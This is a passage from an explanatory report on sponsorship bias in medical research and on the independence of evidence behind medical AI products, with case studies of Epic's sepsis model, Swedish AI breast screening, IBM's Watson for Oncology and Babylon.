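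The effect probably varies between fields, so readers can't subtract a standard amount from every sponsored result. They can't avoid sponsored results either. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined the 600 most-cited clinical trials of those years and found that 68% had industry funding. In 21% of the 600, only industry employees analysed the data.

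Of the 409 trials with industry funding, 89% favoured the sponsor's product in their conclusions. That percentage is hard to interpret on its own because doctors cite successful treatments more than failures, and, as Siena and colleagues say, it doesn't necessarily prove bias. The differences among these trials are more informative. Trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product 92% of the time, compared with 80% for trials that also had other funders. Among sponsored studies that didn't assign patients to treatments at random, most of which had no comparison group, 90 out of 92 favoured the sponsor's product. Favourable results are easier to get without a comparison group, so some of these may be weak evidence that the product works.

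### Experts with personal ties

Besides funding studies, a company can pay an expert directly through consulting fees, speaking fees, travel or shares. This is closer to what happens when an AI company puts a physician on its advisory council. *The ties that bind* (Lundh and Bero, 2017) points out that studies of such payments had given conflicting results, partly because researchers with personal ties also tend to run industry-funded trials.

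Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017), in *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, tried to separate the two. They randomly sampled 195 drug trials from 2013 and looked up the first and last authors, who usually have the most say. They searched these authors' own disclosures, other articles, Google, patent records and a database of payments to American doctors. In 132 of the trials, at least one of these authors had a personal tie to the drug's manufacturer. Of those trials, 78% had a positive result, compared with 52% of the trials whose lead authors had no ties.

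After adjusting for who funded the trial, Ahn and colleagues found an odds ratio of 3.57 (1.7 to 7.7). An odds ratio, the form used for Bayes' rule, looks more dramatic than a comparison of percentages. For example, odds of 78 to 22 are more than three times odds of 52 to 48, even though 78% is only one and a half times 52%. Adjusting for the trial's size, the comparison treatment and other design features changed the ratio very little, to 3.37 (1.4 to 7.9), so larger trials don't explain the association.

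In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Financial ties between researchers and the pharmaceutical industry might distort clinical trial*, a spokesperson for the British drug industry's trade association objected to Ahn and colleagues' study on the grounds that many of the investigators were American, and that in Britain trial funding goes to organisations, not individuals. The first point is fair, but the second is weaker because the study deliberately excluded research grants and counted only personal benefits. A more serious problem is that companies may hire the best researchers, who may be better at choosing drugs that work. The study recorded ties and results at one point in time, so it can't show that the money caused the results.

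Other experts run no trials but read other people's evidence and say whether doctors should use a product. Their verdicts are the nearest thing in medicine to an endorsement. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, reviewed 21 studies of four kinds of verdict: clinical guidelines, reports of committees that advise bodies such as the FDA, opinion pieces such as editorials, and narrative reviews, in which an expert surveys a subject without a systematic search. The ratios in the table show how much more often a verdict was favourable when the experts had financial conflicts of interest:

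| Kind of verdict | Evidence | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 guidelines | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 reports | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 reviews | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 pieces | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| All four together | 13 studies | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |
| Votes of individual committee members | 17,816 votes | 1.14 | 1.07 to 1.21 |

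Each of the first four intervals includes 1, so none of these results would be convincing by itself. But all four point the same way, and the combined interval lies entirely above 1. The reviewers decided to combine them only after seeing the separate results, which weakens the combined result somewhat. The estimate from individual votes is the most precise and the smallest. By that estimate, if committee members without ties vote for approval 60% of the time, members with ties would do so about 68% of the time.

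Opinion pieces had by far the highest ratio, but it was also the least certain. A larger effect there would make sense because editorial writers can choose which studies to discuss and how to interpret them, while guideline panels increasingly have to follow a set method. Experts who give testimonials for an AI company or sit on its advisory council have at least as much freedom as editorial writers.

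These figures don't prove that money changes minds either. An expert who already admires a drug is more likely to accept work from its maker, and 15 of the 21 studies didn't adequately rule out other differences, such as differences between the drugs being judged. Two studies came closer by each comparing a pair of guidelines, one with conflicted authors and one without. In both pairs only the conflicted guideline was favourable, but two pairs are very little evidence. However, eleven of the studies relied entirely on what the experts had disclosed, so they counted anyone who hid a tie as unconflicted, which would tend to understate the gap.

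Whether the payment caused an expert's enthusiasm may not matter much to someone weighing the endorsement. A paid expert's approval is weaker evidence even if the expert was enthusiastic before being paid.

Interests other than money could matter too, but researchers have hardly studied them. In one analysis of 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening, panels that included a radiologist recommended routine screening about twice as often as panels without one (2.10; 0.92 to 4.77). Radiologists know the most about mammograms and also earn part of their living from them, so the comparison can't separate expertise from interest.

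### Does disclosure help?

Medicine's usual remedy is to make experts declare their ties and let readers decide what to do about them, but experts don't always comply. Ahn and colleagues found 34 lead authors with ties they had not declared in their articles, although the journal had given each of them the chance. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2019 review in which 32% of guideline authors had undisclosed financial conflicts.

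Disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire, even when the disclosure is honest, as Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). In their experiment, people guessed the value of the coins in a jar. They saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, but got advice from someone who had examined it more closely. Guessers earned more for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was high. The researchers told only some of the guessers about this conflict of interest.

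Advisers with a conflict of interest recommended higher values than those without one, and they exaggerated even more when the guessers knew about the conflict. The guessers discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they did worse with disclosure than without it. Advisers may have felt free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. They may also have expected the discount and raised their figures to compensate.

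The experiment shows that disclosure can do harm, but not how often it does so in medicine. The advisers had no professional reputation at stake, so they risked less than a physician who exaggerates about a drug under their own name. The guessers also had no colleagues to consult. On the other hand, they knew exactly how the adviser was paid, while patients who read that a doctor "has received fees" from a company know much less.

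Physicians discount a drug trial when they see that a drug company paid for it. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American internists summaries of invented drug trials. The researchers varied each trial's rigour and, separately, whether the summary listed a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no funder. The physicians were more willing to prescribe a drug after a more rigorous trial. But their odds of being willing to prescribe were about half as high when a company had paid as when the NIH had, and they discounted company-funded trials even when the trials were rigorous.

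Whether that was a mistake depends on what the summaries left out. If a physician could see everything relevant about a trial, knowing who funded it would add nothing. But a physician can't tell from a summary how many other trials the company ran and didn't publish, so some discount is reasonable even for a trial that looks excellent. How large the discount should be is much harder to judge. A sponsor that registers its trials, uses a strong comparison treatment and publishes every result deserves a smaller discount than one that does none of these things, but the label "funded by industry" doesn't distinguish between them.

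A second experiment found less evidence of an effect. Researchers showed general practitioners real summaries of industry-funded trials in three versions, one that mentioned neither funding nor conflicts of interest, one that named the funder, and one that disclosed both. The full title of *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* reports "no evidence of a large impact" on the doctors' confidence in the conclusions. The largest contrast in Kesselheim's study was between a company and a public funder, while this experiment compared disclosure with no disclosure. Doctors who read about a new drug may assume that its manufacturer paid for the trial even if the summary doesn't mention funding.

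Oostrom roughly estimated that if everyone correctly discounted psychiatric drug trials for their funding, there would be 10% fewer drug approvals and 8% to 18% fewer prescriptions. If regulators and doctors already do this, these numbers would not change, and there is little evidence on how a trial's funding affects their decisions.

Registration makes companies reveal that a trial exists before anyone knows the result, and it has a better record than naming the funder afterwards. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was smaller among registered trials, and smaller after journals began to require registration. Other changes happened in the same years, so registration may not explain the whole difference, but the finding is consistent with the improvement in antidepressant research. Registration also lets readers look for missing trials instead of guessing how much to discount sponsored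 results.

Some institutions go further and keep conflicted experts out of the decision. The New England Journal of Medicine doesn't accept editorials or narrative reviews from authors with major financial conflicts, which it defines as more than $10,000. The FDA tightened its rules for committee members in 2008, and the one study limited to meetings from that year onwards found a weaker link between financial ties and votes than earlier studies had. In a small field, such rules may leave few experts to ask.

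Another option is to have the data analysed independently. Ahn and colleagues note that medicine once required independent statistical analysis of major trials but largely gave this up in favour of disclosure, and they suggest bringing it back. Outsiders can seldom check an analysis now. Siena and colleagues found that only one of 303 highly cited trials funded solely by industry had data already available to other researchers.

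## How independent are the studies that validate medical AI?

A hospital that wants to know whether an AI product works usually looks for a validation study, which measures how well the finished system performs. European hospitals have little other evidence to use. A company needs a CE mark to sell a medical device in the European Union, and it must provide clinical evidence to get one, but it doesn't have to publish that evidence. Researchers based mainly in the Netherlands have therefore searched the journals twice to see who has tested radiology AI products and how.

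Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found peer-reviewed evidence for 36 of the 100 CE-marked products they examined in 2020. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in a paper with the same main title, repeated the search for 173 products on the market in March 2023 and found evidence for 66%. Part of the improvement came from older products gaining papers. Among the 85 products in both reviews, the share with a paper rose from 39% to 81%, but only about half of the products new to the second review had one. Many companies evidently still start selling a product before anyone publishes a test of it.

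### What the studies measure

A hospital may learn from a paper about a product only that the software gives the same measurement twice. To separate such papers from more useful ones, *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026) rates 60 studies of AI for lung cancer screening on a six-level scale of efficacy, adapted from one that Fryback and Thornbury published in 1991 for medical imaging. The last column of the table shows how many studies reached each level, and some studies count at more than one.

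| Level | What researchers test | Typical measure | Lung studies (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the software works technically and could be useful in a clinic | Agreement between repeated measurements | 13 |
| 2 | How accurate the software is on its own | Share of nodules it finds | 42 |
| 3 | Whether it improves doctors' diagnoses | Radiologists' accuracy with and without it | 15 |
| 4 | Whether it changes what doctors do for patients | Treatment or follow-up scans | 1 |
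| 5 | Whether patients do better | Survival, illness or quality of life | 0 |
| 6 | Whether the benefit to society justifies the cost | Cost per extra year of life, adjusted for its quality | 0 |

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. Software that finds more nodules won't improve a diagnosis if the radiologist had already seen them, and finding a nodule doesn't help a patient if the nodule would never have caused harm. Still, not every product needs evidence from the top of the scale. Van Leeuwen and colleagues argue that accuracy may be enough for software that takes a measurement a radiologist would otherwise take, and that large clinical studies would raise its price.

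In the 2025 review, 57% of the newer papers measured the software's accuracy on its own, and about 24% reached level 3 or higher. The share of products with at least one study at level 3 or higher rose from 18% in 2020 to 31%.

The reviewers called a paper vendor-independent if the author list, funding statement and disclosures showed that the vendor had not helped fund or write it. Of the newer papers, 45% were independent (188 of 421), compared with 49% in the earlier review (116 of 237). The difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 4. These figures count papers, so a popular product may account for several independent studies while its rivals have none.

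Independent researchers can also run an easy test. Only 16% of the newer papers were prospective, meaning that the researchers planned the test before collecting the data. Most of the others used scans that hospitals already had, which makes it easier to select convenient cases. But the share of papers with data from more than one centre rose from 30% to 41%, so fewer products could do well just by suiting one hospital's patients and scanners.

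The lung-screening review found the same share of independent studies, 27 out of 60, but only four were prospective, and six of the 16 products had no peer-reviewed evidence. Even so, Germany's 2024 regulation requires computer-assisted detection for every lung-screening scan, and a British screening programme uses AI alongside radiologists. Antonissen and colleagues suggest an innocent reason for the lack of outcome studies: organised lung screening is still new in much of Europe. But they also cite a review in which AI tended to help readers find more nodules and cancers but also to increase false alarms. A false alarm can lead to further scans or a biopsy, so accuracy figures alone can't show whether patients benefit overall.

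### Do sponsored studies of AI have better results?

The evidence on this is much thinner for AI than for drugs, where Cochrane found favourable results 1.27 times as often in sponsored studies. Husarek, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*, pooled 17 studies of AI that looks for broken bones in X-rays. Fifteen of the studies measured how the AI did on its own:

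| | Industry-funded (4 studies) | Not industry-funded (11 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of patients with a fracture whom the AI flagged | 94% (89% to 97%) | 89% (82% to 94%) |
| Specificity: share of patients without a fracture whom the AI cleared | 86% (83% to 90%) | 90% (87% to 93%) |

Out of 100 patients with fractures and 100 without, the AI in the funded studies would catch five more fractures and raise four more false alarms than the AI in the other studies. Setting the same software to flag more images would have roughly the same effect, so the funded studies don't show a better product overall. The confidence intervals overlap, and Husarek and colleagues didn't test whether chance could explain the differences.

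The studies also differed in how the researchers decided who had a fracture. Most relied on experts who looked at X-rays. If a fracture doesn't show up on the X-ray, the experts miss it too, so the AI's miss isn't counted as an error. Two studies used CT scans, which reveal fractures that X-rays miss, and in those the AI caught only 42% and 72% of fractures, the lowest figures of all. Neither study had industry funding, so the lower average among studies without it may reflect a harder test.

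Sponsorship could still be part of the explanation. If companies avoid comparisons with CT because they expect their products to look worse, they are doing much the same thing as a drug company that picks a weak comparison drug. But two studies can't establish that companies do this, and the one with the 42% figure tested a chest X-ray product, when rib fractures are hard even for radiologists to see on X-rays.

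Sorting the studies by funding has its own problems. One study in the funded group and one in the unfunded group tested BoneView on what appear to be the same patients. Both list 300 people aged 2 to 21, of whom 167 were male and 150 had fractures. Husarek and colleagues write that only 6% of scientific analyses of AI products are independent, which is hard to reconcile with the 49% in the first radiology review. They may have confused independent researchers with independent data. Van Leeuwen and colleagues give 6% as the share of medical deep learning papers that tested an algorithm on independent external data, regardless of who ran the test.

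The finding that matters most to a hospital, that doctors catch more fractures with the AI's help, held up without industry money. In five unfunded studies, they caught 1.15 times as many as without it (1.08 to 1.23), and their specificity barely changed. But only the developers had published tests of OsteoDetect and RBfracture, two of the products on the market.

To isolate the effect of sponsorship, researchers would have to compare funded and unfunded studies of the same product, as Oostrom did for psychiatric drugs. With AI, researchers can also test several programs on the same stored scans, as the Dutch Project AIR did. One unfunded team in the fracture review ran three products on the same 1,500 patients. All three detected more than 90% of the fractures. Two cleared more than 90% of the patients without a fracture, but the third, Rayvolve, cleared only 70%. A buyer who read separate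 studies of the three products could easily have missed that difference.

### What device makers pay clinicians

The radiology reviewers relied on authors to declare their ties. Another source in the United States is Open Payments, a federal database in which drug and device companies report what they pay clinicians and teaching hospitals. David-Dan Nguyen and colleagues searched it for payments connected with 846 AI devices on the FDA's list. According to AuntMinnie's *AI industry paid $39.7M for radiology devices between 2017 and 2023*, they found payments for 79 devices, totalling $179 million from 2017 to 2023.

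About $59 million of this was for research. The other $120 million was general payments, which include consulting fees, travel and meals. General payments doubled from $6.6 million in 2017 to $13.3 million in 2023, when the recipients included 14,066 physicians and 153 teaching hospitals. A few devices account for most of the money. General payments averaged about $1.5 million across the 79 devices, but the median was $142,538.

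*Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Bergman, Patel and Shah, 2025) used the same database and found $59.3 million in payments to 46,315 clinicians over the same years, or about $1,280 each. That is a third of the $179 million that Nguyen and colleagues found. The main known difference is that Nguyen and colleagues also counted payments to teaching hospitals, so their total is not what companies paid individual doctors. Research money often goes to institutions, so it probably explains part of the gap, but it can't explain all of it because the general payments alone are twice the smaller estimate. The rest may be general payments to hospitals, or the two teams may have linked different payments to AI devices.

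The makers of the other 767 devices may also have paid people, even though no payments were recorded. Nguyen and colleagues note that many makers of radiology devices may not be covered by the reporting rules, partly because of how their products reach the market and how insurers pay for them. The totals may also include money that has little to do with AI, since a payment linked to a scanner with an AI feature may concern the scanner itself.

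Clinicians at large, urban teaching hospitals were more likely to receive payments. These hospitals also have the most staff and data for testing AI, so a company looking for a respected clinician to evaluate its product will often find one who already has ties to the industry.

### What regulatory clearance shows

In the United States, most AI devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), in which the company must show the FDA that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Nearly all of the 51 FDA-cleared products in the 2020 radiology review had taken this route. It is real vetting, because the FDA can refuse, but it often doesn't include a trial on patients.

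In a 2024 paper, Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues looked for clinical validation data on 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. They found no published data for 43% of the devices, but a company may have tested its product on patients without publishing the results. Health Imaging's headline about the paper, *Nearly half of FDA cleared AI medical devices have not been validated*, therefore goes too far. About 28% of the devices had been validated retrospectively and another 28% prospectively. Only 22 devices, or 4%, had been through a randomised trial. Some companies had tested their software only on "phantom images", which are scans of artificial objects.

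Recalls give some idea of what clearance misses. In 2025 Lee and colleagues reported in JAMA Health Forum that 60 of 950 authorised AI devices accounted for 182 recalls, about 43% of them within a year of authorisation. Some recalls may be as minor as a software correction. But a recall happens only after somebody notices a fault, so a product that is less accurate than its maker claimed may stay on sale for years.

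The CE mark has not always required an outside audit. In 2020, 32% of the European products were in the lowest risk class, where companies certify their own products. The next class requires an audit by an outside body. Van Leeuwen and colleagues found similar products in different classes, so two competing products with the same mark might have faced very different scrutiny. Stricter European rules have since begun to reduce this difference, but two of the 16 lung-screening products still had certificates from the lowest class under the old rules.

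### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells the records software that more than half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a severe response to infection in which organs begin to fail. About a third of patients who die in hospital have sepsis, and early treatment can save lives. The model calculates a risk score every 15 minutes from the patient's records. Epic developed it with data from 405,000 patient encounters, and by 2021 the model had 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals, according to a news article in the AI Incident Database.

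Epic reported an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model in a confidential information sheet. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher at the University of Michigan, pointed out in Contagion's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools* that the developer alone decides which tests to run for such a sheet and which results to include.

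Hospitals had reasons to adopt Epic's sepsis model that had nothing to do with accuracy, so its use in hundreds of hospitals may not amount to hundreds of endorsements. The model came with their records software at no extra charge. STAT, a news outlet, found that Epic had paid health systems as much as $1 million for adopting its algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Epic replied that its "honor roll" programme was voluntary, and that members had to use a sepsis model but not necessarily Epic's. Even so, a hospital that already had Epic's software could meet the requirement most easily with Epic's own model.

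#### The test at Michigan

Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on records from their own hospital, which was already using it. Their study, published in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, covered 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63.

At the alert threshold the researchers used, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, or 67%. Staff would therefore have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and they would often have known about the sepsis already. Only 183 of the patients the model caught had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 flagged.

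Epic said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that accepts more false alarms in order to catch more cases, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before they switch the model on. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would then have missed even more than 67% of the cases, and its AUC, which covers every possible threshold, would have been the same. Epic's point about the 183 patients is stronger, because some hospitals might accept 38 alerts for each patient whom doctors were about to miss, if staff had time to respond to them all.

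Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from the definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

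The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study by another Michigan team, which analysed the scores of 77,000 patients and showed how much timing matters. Over the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time, better than Epic had reported. When the researchers used only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, the figure fell to 62%. With scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a standard test when doctors suspect a serious infection, it was 53%, barely better than chance. The model seems to have picked up signs that doctors were already worried. A company could therefore truthfully advertise the 87% and still disappoint a hospital that bought the product for early warnings.

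#### The second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the first Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. It uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' data.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's updated sepsis model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. They counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the health system, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. Two Epic employees had given the researchers the company's own figures for the new model, 0.83 to 0.86, in a video meeting. When the researchers moved the cut-off back to the first sign that a clinician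 suspected sepsis, the new model's AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

This time the developer's claim held up. The favourable verdict came partly from Wong and Singh, who had both worked on the 2021 study that found the earlier version inadequate. Their earlier criticism makes the verdict much stronger evidence than praise from a hospital that had never criticised the product.

The new version still has serious limits. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would develop within 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital can't safely copy another's threshold. On Epic's advice, the researchers also ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available. This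 excluded 10% to 30% of the patients with sepsis, for whom the model gave no reliable warning.

Other teams have shown that a model's measured performance depends heavily on the study's method. For *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran the new version at Mass General Brigham's hospitals but hid the scores from clinicians so they couldn't react to them. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used.

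*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas et al., 2026) tested the version without local training at three hospitals near Boston. The AUC was 0.86 by the usual method, which uses each patient's highest score (for sepsis patients, the highest in the eight hours before onset). It fell to 0.62 when the study checked, hour by hour, whether a high score meant that sepsis would follow within eight hours, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly check is closer to what nurses experience, because they have to decide about each alert as it arrives. Wong et al. and Dutta et al. saw smaller drops when they judged individual predictions, perhaps because their hospitals had trained the model locally.

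None of these studies measured whether patients did better. Epic has said that sepsis deaths fell by 22% at Prisma Health after it adopted the first model, and by 7% at Yale, but other changes in care could have contributed. There is better evidence that sepsis alerts in general can help. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial in one emergency department, where a warning in the patient's record and an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. But the benefit depends on staff responding, and at one large health system staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

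Hospitals have been slow to act on the results. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### A trial that supported the product

Breast screening has some of the strongest evidence for medical AI. Antonissen and colleagues single out two large studies that appeared after their search ended, Germany's PRAIM and Sweden's MASAI, and note that such evidence is still rare outside breast imaging. Swedish public bodies and a cancer charity funded MASAI, a randomised trial of Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical.

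The investigators randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the AI group, Transpara first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk and medium-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's marks to help them. In 2025 Hernström and colleagues reported that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. False alarms were about equally common in both groups, and radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings.

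Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help patients, because some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The trial's main test was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Interval cancers tend to be more dangerous, and they include tumours that the radiologists missed. If the AI had led radiologists to overlook important cancers, interval cancers would have become more common and the product would have failed the test.

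In 2026 the investigators reported in The Lancet 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists, but it did not show that AI prevents interval cancers. The result applies to one program in one part of Sweden, and the trial wasn't designed to show whether fewer women die of breast cancer.

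## What had hospitals and physicians tested when they lent their names to AI products?

The Swedish breast-screening trial was a test that an AI product could have failed. Hospitals and physicians who lend their names to AI products have often done something different, such as training the system, appearing at its launch, rating its answers or advising the company. Watson for Oncology, Babylon, ChatGPT Health and OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI are four cases where outsiders can compare what the experts did with what the public probably assumed.

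### Watson for Oncology

In 2012 Memorial Sloan Kettering, a famous cancer hospital in New York, agreed with IBM that its doctors would train IBM's Watson software to recommend treatments for individual cancer patients. IBM began selling the product in Asia a few years later, and by 2018 the company said 230 hospitals were using it.

IBM gave customers the impression that Watson had been trained on data from the hospital's real patients. In February 2017, IBM said on its website that the software compared patient data with thousands of historical cases. In 2018 John Kelly, a senior vice president, told an audience that the software had taken in all of the hospital's data, including past patients and their results.

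Andrew Norden, an oncologist who was then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, had described the training very differently in slides he presented to the division's managers in the summer of 2017. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) described the slides. According to Norden, only one or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer. They used made-up patients, called "synthetic" cases, to teach Watson the treatments they preferred. There were 635 of these cases for lung cancer but only 106 for ovarian cancer, and IBM had chosen the numbers without a statistician's advice.

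Nigam Shah, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told STAT that people believed they were getting the whole hospital's consensus when they were getting the consensus of a small part of it. The hospital's reputation rests on hundreds of specialists who discuss difficult cases, and little of that went into the software.

Memorial Sloan Kettering defended the synthetic cases by saying that the developers had started with historical patients in 2014, but that IBM later decided invented ones were better because cancer treatment changes quickly and old records can teach a system outdated care. That may be a good reason to train a system on synthetic cases, but the finished system should still be tested on real patients' records, which are messier than invented ones.

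#### The unsafe recommendations

According to Norden's slides, IBM's medical specialists and customers had identified "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one, Watson recommended chemotherapy and the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab can cause fatal bleeding, and its label warned doctors not to give it to patients who were bleeding severely.

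The hospital replied that it believed this recommendation came up in system testing and never reached a real patient, and that the software was meant to supplement a doctor's judgement. If the hospital was right about the lung cancer case, somebody was testing the system and finding faults. STAT found no mention of harm to patients in the slides. But customers had also reported bad recommendations, so at least some faults remained when hospitals received the product.

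IBM called the report "not an accurate or timely representation", according to Fortune (2018). It told STAT that it had released 11 updates in the past year, some of which added national treatment guidelines. IBM may well have fixed many of the faults by the time the public heard about them. But in 2017 it was selling the product with the hospital's name attached while its deputy health chief was telling managers that the advice was often inaccurate.

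Memorial Sloan Kettering also told STAT that the tool was "not equivalent to the cancer care delivered at MSK". This fairly described what its endorsement was worth, but many customers had presumably bought the software hoping for something close to MSK's care.

Some of the customers then endorsed Watson themselves. Norden's slides quoted a doctor at Jupiter Hospital in Florida who told IBM that the hospital had bought Watson "for marketing" and couldn't use it for most cases. Doctors at other hospitals that were helping to promote Watson also told IBM privately that it wasn't useful. Counting the 230 hospitals as favourable verdicts would therefore have been badly misleading, as it would have been for the hundreds of hospitals that ran Epic's first sepsis model.

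#### Agreement with doctors is not benefit to patients

IBM and its partner hospitals published studies of Watson. Most measured concordance, or how often the software's advice matched oncologists' decisions. These studies usually compared Watson's advice with the decision of a tumour board, a meeting where surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists agree on a patient's treatment. Watson sorted the possible treatments for the same patient into "Recommended", "For consideration" and "Not recommended", and researchers checked which category included the board's choice.

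Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, combined nine such studies from China, India and South Korea. Seven of them gave full details, for 1,738 patients:

| How Watson classed the board's choice | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 959 | 55% |
| For consideration | 503 | 29% |
| Not recommended | 166 | 10% |
| Not among Watson's options | 110 | 6% |

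Researchers normally counted the first two rows as agreement, which gives 84%, or 81.5% with an eighth study included. This definition is generous because it includes every case where the board's choice was anywhere on Watson's list of acceptable treatments. If only the first row counts, Watson agreed with the boards a little more than half the time. Agreement also varied widely between cancers. By the generous definition, it was 91% for breast cancer that had not spread to distant organs and 42% for stomach cancer that had spread to them, though the second figure comes from only 43 patients.

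Even perfect agreement would not have shown that Watson helped anyone. When Watson recommends the treatment the board would have chosen anyway, the patient gets the same care. Watson could improve the treatment only by disagreeing with the board and being right, which counts as a failure in a concordance study. Vincent The, whose Dutch company MRDM was helping IBM introduce Watson in the Netherlands, told STAT that he wasn't interested in concordance and wanted to know whether the system would challenge doctors' thinking.

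Software that usually agrees with a good tumour board might still be an improvement for a small clinic that has no board of its own. But someone would have had to test it there, since a clinic with fewer specialists may also be less likely to notice dangerous advice.

Disagreement between Watson and doctors is also hard to interpret, because it didn't always mean Watson was wrong. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* reports that economic constraints were the main reason for disagreement in a Chinese comparison. A treatment that suits a patient in New York may be unaffordable in another country, so Watson's recommendation could have been right for patients in New York and the local doctors' choice right for their own.

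To find out whether patients benefited, researchers would have had to follow them, ideally in a trial where only some doctors used Watson. Norden told IBM's managers that the concordance studies were "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". He thought the current system was unlikely to improve costs, quality or compliance with guidelines. With IBM selling the product around the world, he called a rigorous study "a very high-risk endeavor", evidently because he thought Watson might fail it.

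Some of the researchers also had an interest in the answer. For example, IBM Watson Health employees co-wrote *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021), which assessed the software at a Thai hospital. Their employment doesn't make the data wrong. The more basic problem with the concordance studies is that their design couldn't show whether patients did better, no matter who ran them.

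### Babylon

Babylon was a London company that offered video appointments with doctors and a chatbot that assessed people's symptoms. In June 2018 it presented its latest AI at the Royal College of Physicians, the professional body for hospital doctors in Britain. Babylon announced that the AI had scored 81% on sample questions from the exam that trainee general practitioners (GPs) must pass to qualify, and that the average pass mark in recent years was 72%. It also said that the AI diagnosed written cases about as accurately as doctors. The AI got 80% right, while seven doctors ranged from 64% to 94%.

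Hosting a launch doesn't involve testing the product, though an audience could easily have taken the setting as a sign that the college had examined and approved it. Most of the people who ran the comparison with doctors were Babylon employees, but their paper also had co-authors from Imperial College London, Stanford and Yale New Haven Health.

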